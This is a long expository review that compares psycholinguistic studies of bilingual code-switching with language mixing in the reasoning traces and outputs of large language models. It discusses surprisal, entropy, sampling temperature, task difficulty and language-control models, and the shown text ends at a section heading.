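*Codeswitching and predictability of meaning in discourse* (Myslín and Levy, 2015) uses three hours of everyday conversation among five Czech-English bilinguals in California. It concentrates on the two oldest speakers, who grew up with Czech and learned English after moving to the United States in their early thirties. These two often spoke a phrase in Czech and switched to English for its last word. Myslín and Levy compared 253 such phrases with 472 that stayed in Czech to the end. The speakers confirmed that they could have ended all 472 in English.

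In one conversation, a speaker trying to persuade a friend not to go out with a woman says "Tady vidíš že ona je in need" ("Here you see that she is in need") and then "A potřebuje entertainment" ("And she needs entertainment"). The speaker expresses the idea of need in English when it is new ("in need") and in Czech when it comes up again ("potřebuje"). The new idea in the second sentence, entertainment, is in English.

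To measure predictability, Myslín and Levy played the conversations to eleven other Czech-English bilinguals, with a tone in place of the last word of each phrase. The listeners had up to six guesses and could answer in either language, so they only had to predict the meaning. On average, 25.4% of listeners guessed correctly when the speaker had said the word in English, compared with 41.9% when the speaker had said it in Czech.

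The English words could have been harder to guess for another reason, such as part of speech, since these speakers switched mostly on nouns, which may be harder to guess than other words. Myslín and Levy therefore included ten other factors in their statistical model, such as part of speech, word length and frequency in each language, nearby trigger words, and the language in which someone had last mentioned the same thing. Predictability still helped explain the switching, and only part of speech explained more of it. For one speaker, the odds of a switch were about 5.8 times as high for words one standard deviation harder to guess than average as for words one standard deviation easier. For the other speaker, they were about 1.8 times as high, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

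Two speakers are too few to establish how bilinguals in general behave. The guessing game also counted a guess only if it was the actual word or the speaker's own translation of it, so a word with many near-synonyms would look unpredictable even if its meaning was obvious. Still, the difference is large and remained after many controls. Myslín and Levy suggest that the switch alerts listeners to new information, but a word that listeners can't predict may also be one that the speaker is slow to retrieve.

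### Surprisal in Chinese forum posts

In *Surprisal Predicts Code-Switching in Chinese-English Bilingual Text*, Calvillo, Fang and colleagues (2020) tested both surprisal and entropy. They collected posts from Chinese student forums at three Pennsylvania universities. The posts were mostly in Chinese with some English. For example, one said that the laundry room is in the "basement", with only that word in English.

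Calvillo and colleagues measured the surprisal of the Chinese word that the writer could have used instead of an English one such as "basement". Measuring the English word itself would have been circular, since any English word is improbable after a run of Chinese ones. Five bilinguals translated the English parts into Chinese, and the researchers left out proper names, slang and words with no clear Chinese equivalent. They then paired each translated sentence with a sentence of similar structure that the same writer had written entirely in Chinese, which gave 1,476 pairs.

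The probabilities came from a simple language model, trained on the Chinese Wikipedia, that predicts each word from the four before it. Words with higher surprisal were more likely to be switch points, even after controlling for word frequency, word length, part of speech and sentence length. The effect was modest. The odds of a switch were about 1.4 times as high for words one standard deviation above average surprisal as for those one standard deviation below. Since half the sentences had contained a switch, this is roughly the difference between a 45% and a 55% chance.

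Entropy did not predict switching, even when it was the only factor in the statistical model. Calvillo and colleagues had expected it to, and they suggest it didn't because writers already know what they mean. After "the laundry room is in the", the language model spreads its probabilities over many places, but a writer who does the laundry there every week has only one in mind. This explanation is plausible, but the language model may also have been too crude. It used only four words of context and was trained on encyclopedia articles, whereas the posts were about things like housing and second-hand goods.

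The surprisal result also has a weakness. The study compared translations with sentences originally written in Chinese, and translators may choose slightly unusual wording, which would raise the surprisal. Native speakers rated a sample of the translations 4.08 out of 5 for fluency on average, but there is no matching score for the other sentences, so a small difference could go unnoticed. Myslín and Levy provide some support for the result, since they found a similar one for speech using human listeners and no translated sentences.

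Researchers who study people's word choices often estimate predictability with a language model, as Calvillo and colleagues did. Myslín and Levy used listeners instead because the simple models common at the time took too little of the conversation into account. Both methods estimate what a reader or listener might expect, but the speaker's own probabilities remain unknown.

### Nine confusion points in Command R

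Researchers can read the probabilities a language model used to produce its text. Marchisio and colleagues did so for the 15 replies by Command R, an ordinary chat model, in which they had found nine confusion points.

The software chose each token by nucleus sampling. This method keeps the smallest group of the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set value, here 0.75. It then rescales the probabilities in this group, called the nucleus, so that they add up to one, and draws a token at random. If the top token has a probability of 0.8, the nucleus contains only that token, so it is always chosen.

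At the nine confusion points, the nucleus contained 3.56 tokens on average, compared with 1.61 elsewhere. The average entropy was 1.228, compared with 0.356 elsewhere. In one reply, the English word "called" was only the third most likely token, but its probability within the nucleus was 0.221, and the software happened to draw it.

Replies with a confusion point had almost the same average entropy as replies without one (0.353 and 0.365), so Command R's uncertainty was local and not generally higher in the mixed replies.

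Nine points from five replies is a very small sample, and part of the pattern comes from how the software draws tokens. A lower-ranked English token can enter the text only where the nucleus contains at least two tokens, so accidental switches will occur only at those positions, even if uncertainty has no special connection with language.

The comparison group also exaggerates the contrast. "Elsewhere" covers 1,491 other tokens, many of which must have been nearly certain, such as the second half of a word or the end of a stock phrase. Points where a new noun or verb begins would be a fairer comparison, because the entropy may be just as high there when the text stays in Chinese.

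### Temperature

If accidental draws cause switches, making the draws less random should make switches less frequent. Temperature (*T*) controls how random the draws are. The software divides every token's score by *T* before converting the scores into probabilities. A low temperature increases the differences between the scores, so the leading tokens gain probability and the rest lose it. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding.

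The toy example about the quick brown fox shows how this can exclude a language. At a temperature of 1, the nucleus contains four of the five candidates, including the Chinese word for "fox", which the software would draw 16% of the time. At 0.5, three English words are enough to reach the limit of 0.75, so the Chinese word falls outside the nucleus and the software can't draw it.

Marchisio and colleagues tested Command R at different temperatures in six languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Excluding replies with whole lines in the wrong language, an average of 13.5% of replies contained stray English words at a temperature of 1, compared with 2.8% at zero. For Chinese, the rate fell from 25.3% to 4.1%. So random sampling explains most of the stray English at high temperatures, but some remains at zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. In those cases, the English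 word must have been the most probable token, as Zhang and colleagues often found in Qwen3-8B's translations.

Even then, the English word may not begin the most probable continuation. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, whereas beam search follows several continuations at once and prefers the one with the highest overall probability. With beam search, the share of Command R replies free of stray English rose from 97.8% to 99.0%. This gain is small, and the result for greedy decoding differed by 0.6 points between two of the paper's tables. But one would expect a gain if an English token is sometimes the most probable only because the probability of Chinese is divided among several words, as it might be with "undefined".

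### Why reasoning traces need their own measurements

Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, so every language switch in QwQ-32B-Preview's reasoning traces was to the top-ranked token, and none was an accident of sampling like the word "called". The switches therefore don't establish that the model also switches to English when it is uncertain.

A token can rank first at any level of uncertainty. An English token could rank first with a probability of 0.98, or with 0.30 against several Chinese tokens at 0.20 each. Its surprisal would be 0.03 bits in the first case and 1.74 bits in the second. Greedy decoding always chooses the least surprising token available, so the chosen token's surprisal can't be higher than the entropy, which is the average surprisal over all the tokens.

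Sampling may still cause some switches in ordinary use of reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers had reported a lot of language mixing, but in tests by Li and colleagues the model mixed languages on only 10.9% of Chinese problems, compared with 27.1% for DeepSeek-R1, which was trained partly to keep to one language. Li and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding may explain the discrepancy. Running both models on the same problems at several temperatures would test this explanation and show how many of the switches users see are accidental.

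### Language entropy

Li and colleagues calculated one kind of uncertainty in QwQ-32B-Preview, which they call language entropy. They used it to find places where the model had not switched languages but plausibly could have, so that they could compare what happened with and without a switch at the same place.

At each step, they add up the probabilities of all English tokens and, separately, of all Chinese tokens. They rescale the two totals to add up to one, giving *p*′(en) and *p*′(ch), and calculate

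*H* = −*p*′(en) log₂ *p*′(en) − *p*′(ch) log₂ *p*′(ch)

They then multiply *H* by the original combined probability of English and Chinese. This step matters in mathematical text. If a digit has probability 0.96 and English and Chinese have 0.02 each, *H* is at its maximum of 1 bit, although the next token will almost certainly be a digit. Multiplying by 0.04 reduces it to 0.04. If English and Chinese have 0.40 each, the result is 0.80.

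Li and colleagues could force the model to switch at points where language entropy was high but the model had stayed in one language. Their method relies on the model sometimes not switching when both languages are likely, so high language entropy is not enough to produce a switch. It is not necessary either, because a switch to English at a probability of 0.9, with Chinese at 0.1, has a language entropy of only 0.47.

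Li and colleagues do not report the language entropy at the places where the model switched by itself. They must have calculated it, because they gave it to the small network they trained to judge whether each switch would help. Publishing those values, with values for similar words that stayed in Chinese, would be a quick way to learn whether the model is almost evenly split between the two languages when it switches naturally in a reasoning trace.

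### "Wait" and "maybe"

Some of the printed switches occur at words such as "wait a minute", "maybe" and "perhaps", where the trace is about to change direction. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found high entropy at words like these. They had Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, solve problems from a difficult American mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy before each of more than a million tokens. The entropy was below 0.01 for about half the tokens, so the next token was practically certain, and above 0.672 for only 20%.

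The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "since" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can go in different directions from there. To test this, they changed the temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672. Lowering the temperature, which makes the choice of token less random, reduced the model's scores much more at the high-entropy tokens than at the others.

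If switches into English happen at forks, RLVR probably did not create those forks. Wang, Yu and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B before and after RLVR, using the same responses. Of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, more than 86% were the same in both versions. RLVR might still have changed the direction the reasoning takes at a fork, or its language.

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) complicates the account of "wait". It compares the 1% of tokens with the lowest probability and the 1% with the highest entropy. "Wait", "But" and "Perhaps" often appear in the low-probability group, while the high-entropy group consists mainly of items such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. The two studies group tokens differently, since Wang, Yu and colleagues averaged entropy over all occurrences of each token and considered only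 tokens that occurred more than 100 times. But the second study suggests that "wait" does not always indicate high entropy. It may sometimes be an improbable word at a point where the model gave another token a high probability.

Greedy decoding rules that out for the QwQ-32B-Preview traces. The findings about forks come from sampled text, and neither study examines language switches. They give a reason to look for high entropy at the model's switches but don't show that it is there.

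No published study seems to have measured token entropy at the natural switch points of a model trained with RLVR. One of the closest studies, *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), tracks entropy during reinforcement learning in which a model practises reasoning in several languages. The entropy starts higher than in ordinary training, falls below it, and later reaches a similar level as the model comes to reason mostly in English. The study averages entropy over the model's output, so it can't show what happens at a switch. Deng and colleagues and *Qwen-Scope* follow the tokens leading up to unexpected Chinese, but they measure the activity of a language feature, not entropy.

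Searching for the word "entropy" is also a poor way to find such a measurement. The entropy that Wang and colleagues used to compare school subjects is calculated from the languages of finished lines. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) defines a "language confusion entropy" that depends on which language the user expected. Suppose that a reply should be in German, and that German has a probability of 0.9 and Spanish 0.1. The confusion entropy is then 0.35 bits, but it rises to 3.13 bits if the probabilities are swapped. Ordinary entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases because it ignores which language was expected.

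### Separating language from meaning

Even a direct measurement of token entropy would be hard to interpret, because the next token can be uncertain in more than one way. The model's probabilities may be divided between "basement" and "attic", or between the English and Chinese words for "basement". Provided that every token belongs to one language, the entropy splits exactly into two parts:

*H*(token) = *H*(language) + *H*(token | language)

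The first part is the uncertainty about the language of the next token. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain once the language was known. In mathematical text, digits and symbols would need their own category, as a third "language".

Suppose there are two possible meanings, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the model can use only Chinese, the entropy is 0.47 bits, as in the first example. If it is equally likely to express each meaning in Chinese or English, there are four possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy is 1.47 bits. The extra bit comes entirely from uncertainty about which language the model will use. The table compares these two cases with two others, treating every word as a single token.

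| Possible next tokens | *H*(token) | *H*(language) | *H*(token \| language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Basement" 0.9 and "attic" 0.1, both in Chinese | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| The same two meanings, each equally likely in Chinese or English | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| "Basement" 0.9 in Chinese, with the other 0.1 spread evenly over 1,000 Chinese words | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 |
| A Chinese word that continues the calculation 0.5, and English "wait" 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

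The second and third rows have the same total entropy, but in the second, the Chinese and English words for "basement" are equally probable, while in the third, one token is far more probable than any other. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) criticises entropy because a clear favourite followed by a long tail of unlikely tokens gives a high value, although the choice isn't close. The paper instead uses the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is 0 in the second row and almost 0.9 in the third. The gap is more relevant than entropy for greedy decoding, because a switch depends only on which token is most probable.

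The last row shows a limit of the formula. It counts all the uncertainty as uncertainty about language, but the uncertainty is about whether to continue or to stop and check, and that choice determines the language. This could well describe the switches at "wait" and "maybe", if the model has learned to begin its self-corrections in English. To find out, researchers would have to group tokens by meaning and measure how uncertain the language is *within* each group, for example by comparing the probability of "wait" with that of its Chinese equivalents. If the Chinese equivalents have almost no probability, the model is uncertain about its next step and not about which language to use.

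The averages alone are not enough to sort the nine confusion points in Command R this way. An entropy of 1.228 might mean the model's probability was spread across languages, across meanings, or both. Reporting *H*(language) for the same points would narrow this down.

### Whose uncertainty?

Surprisal splits the same way as entropy. In the second row of the table, the English word "attic" has a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of 4.32 bits. Of these, 3.32 bits come from the unlikely meaning and 1 bit from the choice of English. Both studies of people leave out the part that comes from the choice of language. Myslín and Levy accepted guesses in either language, and Calvillo and colleagues translated everything into Chinese before measuring surprisal. A model's token entropy includes both parts.

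The studies also differ in whose uncertainty they describe. The research on people concerns the uncertainty of a listener, or of a language model standing in for a reader, while the speaker presumably knows what they are about to say. In Command R, the probabilities come from the system producing the text. Because these are different quantities, the finding that entropy did not predict switches in forum posts neither supports nor undermines the finding that entropy was high at Command R's confusion points.

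Myslín and Levy's guessing game roughly separates how well people predict the language of a word from how well they predict its meaning. Most first guesses were in Czech, but listeners guessed in English first 38.4% of the time when the missing word was in English, compared with 23.6% when it was in Czech. They could therefore partly anticipate the switch, even though they were worse at guessing the meaning of the words on which it occurred.

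Researchers could apply the human test to a reasoning model almost unchanged. They would translate the English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese traces into Chinese, measure the surprisal of the translations with a separate language model, and compare it with the surprisal of similar words that QwQ had written in Chinese. If QwQ resembles the people in these studies, the translated words should be harder to predict.

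The words at which a reasoning model switches language may not be hard to predict. In the trace about polar coordinates, the model first switched to English for "undefined" in a sentence about dividing by zero, where almost any reader who knows some mathematics could guess the word. Repetition can't explain that first use, but it may explain why the same English words return later in the trace, since the speakers Myslín and Levy studied also tended to keep a word in the language in which someone had last used it.

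## Difficulty, effort and language control

Bilinguals can usually keep to one language when they need to, even though words from the other come to mind. Psycholinguists use the term "language control" for the processes that make this possible. If control takes effort, a hard task or a distraction should change how often people switch. Language mixing in reasoning models also tends to increase as problems get harder, and one model almost completely stopped reasoning in Bengali when the mathematics problems got one level harder. But it isn't obvious what effort would mean for a model.

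### Suppressing the stronger language

The best-known account of language control is the Inhibitory Control Model, which David Green published in 1998. *Differential adaptation of bilingual language control to cognitive load* (Liu, Chaouch-Orozco and Sperlich, 2026) describes how the model works at two levels when a Chinese-English bilingual names pictures in English. Before a picture appears, the speaker can prepare to name it in English and suppress the competing task of naming it in Chinese. Once the picture appears, the speaker also suppresses the Chinese word itself, in proportion to how strongly it is activated.

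This leads to the surprising prediction that, for people who speak one language better than the other, switching into the stronger language should slow them down more than switching into the weaker one. When a native Chinese speaker with weaker English names a dog in English, the Chinese word is highly active and needs strong suppression. If the next picture has to be named in Chinese, some of that suppression is still in place and slows the speaker down. Switching from Chinese to English is easier because the weaker English words needed little suppression.

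*Language Dominance and Sociolinguistic Experience Are Related to Language Control* describes a 1999 experiment by Meuter and Allport in which bilinguals named single digits in the language indicated by a cue. They were slower when the language changed from one digit to the next, and the delay was longer when they switched into their dominant language.

The difference between the two directions has proved unreliable. *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects* (Gade, Declerck and colleagues, 2021) combined 73 studies and found little evidence that the difference is general. Some studies found equal delays even in second-language learners who were clearly better at their first language, for whom the inhibitory account predicts a large difference. Liu and colleagues also found no reliable difference when Chinese-English bilinguals named pictures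 in the language indicated by a coloured frame. Switching into Chinese added 102 milliseconds on average, and switching into English added 87.

The delay when speakers switch languages can be explained without suppression. *Effects of Naming Language and Switch Predictability on Switch Costs* describes a rival account in which the language a speaker has just used stays active for a while and interferes with the next one.

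When a whole block was in one language, the participants of Liu and colleagues named pictures faster in Chinese (783 milliseconds) than in English (826). When the coloured frames mixed the two languages, they were slower in Chinese (988 milliseconds) than in English (870). The usual explanation for this reversal is still that people suppress Chinese throughout the mixed block, but Gade and colleagues found little evidence that the reversal is general either.

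### Relaxing control

Suppressing a language makes sense when the listener doesn't understand it, but may be wasted effort where everyone speaks both languages and mixes them freely. Green and Li (2014), in *A control process model of code-switching*, proposed that speakers adjust how they control their languages to the kind of switching they do. Özkara, Cedden and colleagues (2025), in *Code-switching and cognitive control*, explain the model in terms of gates through which words enter the plan for a sentence.

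Under competitive control, only one language's gate is open. Under coupled control, one gate is open and the other is "on the latch", so the speaker can briefly let in a word that fits better. This produces insertions, such as a Turkish-German bilingual's "Bütün Flughafen'ı buldum" ("I found the entire airport"), where the German word for "airport" takes a Turkish ending. Coupled control also allows a sentence to begin in Turkish and end in German. Under open control, words and grammar from both languages enter freely, which suits people who switch several times within a sentence.

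Habitual code-switchers should therefore use less effort on control, at least while they are code-switching. This fits the experiments in which bilinguals named things faster when they could choose the language freely. *The Quest for Signals in Noise* also reviews recordings of brain activity in Arabic-English bilinguals, in which regions involved in switching on cue were less active when the switching was more natural. But insertions may still take some effort. Özkara and colleagues note that a later version of the model includes the effort of leaving the main language and returning to it.

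It is less certain whether the gates exist. Green (2016), in *Language control and code-switching*, left open whether people relax control when they code-switch or keep the usual strict control and switch very often. Earlier, in *Language control in bilinguals*, Green and Abutalebi had proposed that control adapts to the settings in which a person regularly uses each language. *Predictions about the Cognitive Consequences of Language Switching on Executive Functioning* argues that predictions from this hypothesis fail more often than not. Those predictions concern general mental abilities, such as ignoring distractions, so their failure is only weak evidence about control during speech.

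### What strain does to speakers

These ideas lead to different predictions about speakers under strain. If control draws on limited attention, a tired or distracted speaker should sometimes fail to suppress the stronger language. Words from that language should slip out even in front of a listener who doesn't know it, and the speaker may then have to correct them. But if staying in one language takes effort, strained speakers should relax control and switch more, mainly with listeners who know both languages, and the switches should make speaking easier. Both accounts predict more switching, so counting switches isn't enough to tell them apart. Switching itself may also take effort, in which case strain should reduce it.

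Liu and colleagues tested how distraction affected 78 students in China who had learned English at school. The students named pictures in one language only, in the language shown by a frame, or in whichever language came to mind fastest. In one of two sessions, they also listened to tones and pressed a key whenever they heard a particular one.

The distracting tones slightly reduced free switching. With them, the share of Chinese answers that came straight after an English one fell from 42.3% to 39.3%, and the share of English answers that came straight after a Chinese one fell from 25.3% to 23.1%. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people recalled pictures while doing a second task that involved sorting by meaning. People switched less within sentences when the second task was demanding.

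These results count against both predictions of more switching, but they are consistent with the idea that free choice saves effort. The tones slowed naming by 72 milliseconds in the English-only block and by 100 milliseconds when a frame required Chinese. When students chose the language themselves, the tones slowed naming by 38 milliseconds in Chinese and 20 in English, and this effect was not statistically significant. The saving may come from being free to stay or switch rather than from switching itself. Free choice still took effort, though, because students responded to the tones more slowly and less accurately when naming involved switching, especially when a frame dictated it.

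There was little sign that control failed. Errors in the blocks with frames did not rise significantly, though Liu and colleagues group wrong-language answers with hesitations and other mistakes, which could hide a small rise in wrong-language answers. The tones also increased the delay for Chinese relative to English in those blocks from 118 to 159 milliseconds. Chinese should have become easier to use if the students had been losing their ability to suppress it.

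Strain could still lead bilinguals to compensate by switching into their stronger language. Li and colleagues cite Hanna Lehti-Eklund's study of students in a foreign-language classroom, who switched to their first language to sort out communication problems. Liu and colleagues suggest something similar happened in their free-choice block, where students used English if it came quickly and fell back on Chinese if it didn't.

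If distraction had increased this fallback, the students should have given a larger share of their answers in Chinese, and apparently they didn't. A speaker has to leave Chinese before switching into it again, so there must be almost as many switches in one direction as in the other. Given that, the percentages above imply that about 37% of the answers were in Chinese both with and without the tones. However, the pictures had very common names, so the students' English probably seldom failed. Compensatory switching should be easier to find with rarer words or less fluent speakers.

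### Insertion and abandonment in reasoning traces

A reasoning trace can switch to another language for a few words and then return, or it can stay in the new language. The words themselves may explain a brief switch, for example if they are a technical term, but an explanation of a lasting switch has to cover everything after it.

The main studies of difficulty in reasoning models differ in which of these they detect. Li and colleagues count switches. Wang and colleagues calculate the entropy of languages across a trace's lines. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, label each trace with a single language and check whether it is the one they requested. The table shows these measures for three hypothetical traces for a Chinese problem.

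| Trace | Switches, as in Li and colleagues | Entropy of lines, as in Wang and colleagues | In the requested language, as in Shafique and Marchisio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, with one English phrase inside a line | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Chinese for half the lines, then English | 1 | 0.69 | Depends on the detector |
| English from the first word | 0 | 0 | No |

A model that moved entirely to English on hard problems would score worst on the last measure and perfectly on the other two, so a rise in one measure doesn't confirm a rise in another.

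### Longer traces and harder puzzles

When QwQ-32B-Preview answered Chinese problems, its longer traces had slightly more switches per token and a larger share of English text. Harder problems also led to longer traces. Li and colleagues conclude that the model mixes languages more as a strategy for difficult problems. But they don't compare easy and hard problems at the same trace length, so length alone could explain the increase.

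The share of English could grow with trace length even if difficulty had no effect. Suppose a trace has a 1 in 10,000 chance at every token of switching permanently to English. A trace of 1,000 tokens would then be about 5% English on average, and a trace of 10,000 tokens about 37%, because a longer trace has more chances to switch and more tokens left after switching.

This doesn't explain the rise in switches per token, since a constant chance of inserting English would give a constant rate. The true rise may be steeper than the measured one, because an English heading such as "Final Answer" raises the rate more in a short trace than in a long one. But Li and colleagues let each trace run until it ended or began to loop. A loop that contains an English phrase adds two switches every time it repeats, so a few looping traces could inflate the rate among the longest traces.

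Abandonment appears in what Li and colleagues call full switches. In one trace, the model writes in Chinese that the question may contain a mistake or that it may have misunderstood. It then switches to English with "perhaps the problem is to show that CD = 4" and continues in English. This resembles compensatory switching because the model switches when its attempt is failing.

The model's frequent failures after a full switch are weak evidence that switching is useless, because a model stuck on a hard problem will often fail whatever it does. A better test would compare traces that got stuck and switched with traces that got stuck and stayed in Chinese, but Li and colleagues give no counts for either group.

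This model is also only slightly better in English than in Chinese on the main set of problems, MATH500, where it solved 92.6% with English prompts and 90.6% with Chinese prompts. The gap was larger on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, where it solved 16 of 30 problems in English and 11 in Chinese. If full switches are compensatory, they should be more common on problems like these than on equally hard ones that the model solves equally well in both languages.

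Wang and colleagues varied difficulty more directly, using puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out which characters are which from what they say about each other. The puzzles get harder as the number of characters rises from two to eight, but the kind of text stays the same, so an increase in mixing can't come from the question containing more equations. Wang and colleagues found the same trend from elementary to college mathematics, where equations might explain it.

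Across twelve models and six languages, the entropy of the traces mostly rose with the number of characters. In the Hindi traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the share of Latin script grew and the share of Hindi script shrank, so the extra mixing was probably a shift towards English.

However, Wang and colleagues analysed only traces that reached a final answer, which could exaggerate the trend. For example, a model might produce ten traces for a hard Hindi puzzle, five in Hindi and five that switch to English. If three of the Hindi traces never finish, English appears in five of the remaining seven, even though the model is no more likely to use it. Reporting the languages of the unfinished traces would show how much excluding them affects the trend.

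Wang and colleagues also looked at the leading tokens in the model's intermediate layers, as Nie and colleagues did with Llama3-8B. For Hindi puzzles, most leading tokens were in Latin script until the final layers, where Hindi appeared. Latin script was more dominant in harder puzzles.

The model therefore seems to switch from English to Hindi only in its final layers, and less often on hard puzzles. A rise in English might mean that this last step is failing, without any of the suppression that Green describes in people. But the final layers directly determine the written words, so they will inevitably agree with the trace to some extent. This agreement doesn't establish that difficulty acts on the earlier layers first.

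### Giving up Bengali

Shafique and Marchisio gave models mathematics problems in eight languages and at four levels of difficulty, from school mathematics to olympiad and research problems. They followed each problem with an instruction, in the same language, to think and answer in that language. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, usually followed the instruction at the easiest level. At the next level, it almost never followed it in Bengali or Swahili, and seldom in Telugu.

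| Language | Traces in the requested language, easiest level | Next level | Correct answers, easiest level | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 47.5% | 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 22.9% | 41.9% |

Accuracy rose as the problems got harder, although it would be expected to fall. It probably rose because the model reasons much better in the language it switched to, presumably English in most cases.

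The Swahili results count against calling this compensatory switching. At the easiest level, the model stayed in Swahili in nine out of ten traces, even though it got fewer than one answer in twenty right. A person doing that badly in a weak language would have good reason to switch. The model switched only at the next level, so poor results were not enough to make it change language.

The change of level may matter because of the problems' style rather than their difficulty. One of the easiest problems is a story about a woman who sells her ducks' eggs. The next level covers high-school and university mathematics, which probably contains more notation and fewer everyday words. A model that learned mathematics mainly from English text might respond to that style, whether or not the problem is hard for it. Researchers could test this by comparing hard word problems with easy university exercises.

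The instruction may also have had little influence on the hardest problems. Shafique and Marchisio also tested the model with an instruction that let it reason in any language and required only the answer to be in the requested one. On the hardest problems, fewer than 90% of its traces matched the language of the problem in six of the eight languages. The count was also six when the model was told to reason in that language. Comparing the two instructions at the easiest level would show whether the model used Bengali there because of the instruction or would have done so anyway.

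Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a larger reasoning model, had no such collapse in any language. In Arabic, no collapse was possible because none of its traces were in Arabic at any difficulty level. Its trace for the Arabic version of the duck problem begins "Okay, let's see" and continues in English, and only the answer is in Arabic. The problem needs one addition, one subtraction and one multiplication, so difficulty is very unlikely to explain why the trace isn't in Arabic.

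Difficult mathematics doesn't seem to be enough to cause a collapse by itself. The share of answers in the requested language fell by 30 points or more between neighbouring levels in four of the five reasoning models that Shafique and Marchisio tested, but in none of the three ordinary chat models. The reasoning version of Phi-4-mini had such a drop in four languages, while the chat version had none. Reasoning training, or the long traces it leads to, appears to contribute.

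### What load could mean for a model

A person has limited attention, and a second task uses up some of it. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, however hard the problem is, and it doesn't get tired. Load can therefore explain a model's behavior only if it means something else that changes between easy and hard problems.

The length of the trace is an obvious candidate. If every token carries the same small chance *h* of abandoning the requested language, the share of traces that keep to it falls with their length *L*:

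share = *e*^(−*hL*)

When the requested language was Russian, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B kept to it in 97.1% of traces at the easiest level and 86.7% at the hardest. The formula gives these figures if traces for the hardest problems are about five times as long as those for the easiest. That is plausible, since QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 2,093 tokens on MATH500 in Chinese and 11,095 on AIME.

If length alone explained the fall from 97.9% to 1.6% in Bengali, traces would have to be almost 200 times as long at the second difficulty level as at the first. If the easiest problems took 500 tokens, the next ones would need nearly 100,000, more than the limit of 65,536 that Shafique and Marchisio set. So length might explain the gradual decline in Russian, but it can't by itself explain the sharp drop in Bengali.

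Another possibility is that a long trace leaves the language instruction too far back for the model to keep following it. But models tend to continue in the language they have been using, so a trace that has been in the requested language until then should help the model stay in it. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking writes its answer after the whole trace, when the instruction is farthest away. Even at the hardest level, at least 90% of its answers were in the requested language for each of the eight languages. Distance evidently doesn't prevent every model from following a language instruction.

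If distance from the instruction causes the collapse in the DeepSeek model, its traces should begin in Bengali and switch to English later, and repeating the instruction every few hundred tokens should help. If the traces are in English from the first word, neither distance nor the length of the reasoning can be the cause. Recording the position of the first switch would distinguish these cases, which a single label for each trace can't do.

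Weaker skill in a language is the explanation closest to what drives compensatory switching in people. The DeepSeek model broadly fits it, mostly staying in English and Chinese but switching out of Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. But the model also switched out of French and mostly stayed in Russian. The contrast was even sharper in OLMo-3-7B-Think. Averaged over the four levels, 99.4% of its traces were in Russian when the prompt asked for Russian, but only 0.4% were in French when the prompt asked for French. It seems unlikely that the model is so much worse at French. A difference in the reasoning examples it was trained on seems more likely, though Shafique and Marchisio don't trace the cause.

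Shafique and Marchisio's experiments with compressed models provide a rough test of whether keeping to a language depends on spare capacity. Developers often use quantisation, which saves memory by storing a model's internal numbers less precisely but usually lowers accuracy. If a model needed its full capacity to stay in a language, quantisation should make it stray more. All three methods they tried lowered the average accuracy of both the DeepSeek and OLMo models. However, one method reduced the share of the DeepSeek model's Russian traces that were in Russian from 88.9% to 61.4%, while raising the share of OLMo's Chinese traces that were in Chinese from 11.3% to 44.2%. A general loss of capacity can't easily explain changes in opposite directions.

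A closer parallel to the experiments on people would keep the problem the same and add a second task. For example, a model could solve the duck problem in Bengali while numbering its steps with successive primes. If it then changed to English more often, the second task would be the cause, because the original problem's style and difficulty would be unchanged. Researchers would need to count insertions and abandonment separately. Distracted speakers switched less within sentences, so a model that resembled them would insert fewer English words under load, even if it became more likely to give up Bengali.

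## Listeners, private thinking and training rewards

A Turkish-German bilingual might say "Flughafen" to a cousin in Berlin but use the Turkish word for "airport" with an aunt who knows no German. The German word may come to mind first in both conversations, in which case the listener explains the difference. A reasoning trace has no such listener. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so nobody needs to understand the steps. A bilingual working through a problem alone may therefore be a better comparison than one in conversation.

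### Language mode and identity

Grosjean, who proposed the complementarity principle, also describes different language modes in bilinguals. In a monolingual mode, a speaker keeps one language as inactive as possible, usually because the listener doesn't know it. In a bilingual mode, both languages are active and the speaker uses words from either. Many conversations fall between the two, for example when the listener knows both languages but dislikes mixing. The mode mainly affects how often people switch, while a word that is slow to come to mind or a name shared by both languages affects where they switch.

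People also switch for social reasons. *Expecting the unexpected* (Tomić and Valdés Kroff, 2021) lists uses that sociolinguists have described, including expressing an identity, saving face and reporting what someone else said. In one of its examples, an Arabic speaker who presumably knew the Arabic word uses the French "la diarrhée" in an otherwise Arabic sentence. Bilinguals often switch for embarrassing subjects, possibly because switching makes them easier to mention or hear about.

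### A switch as a warning

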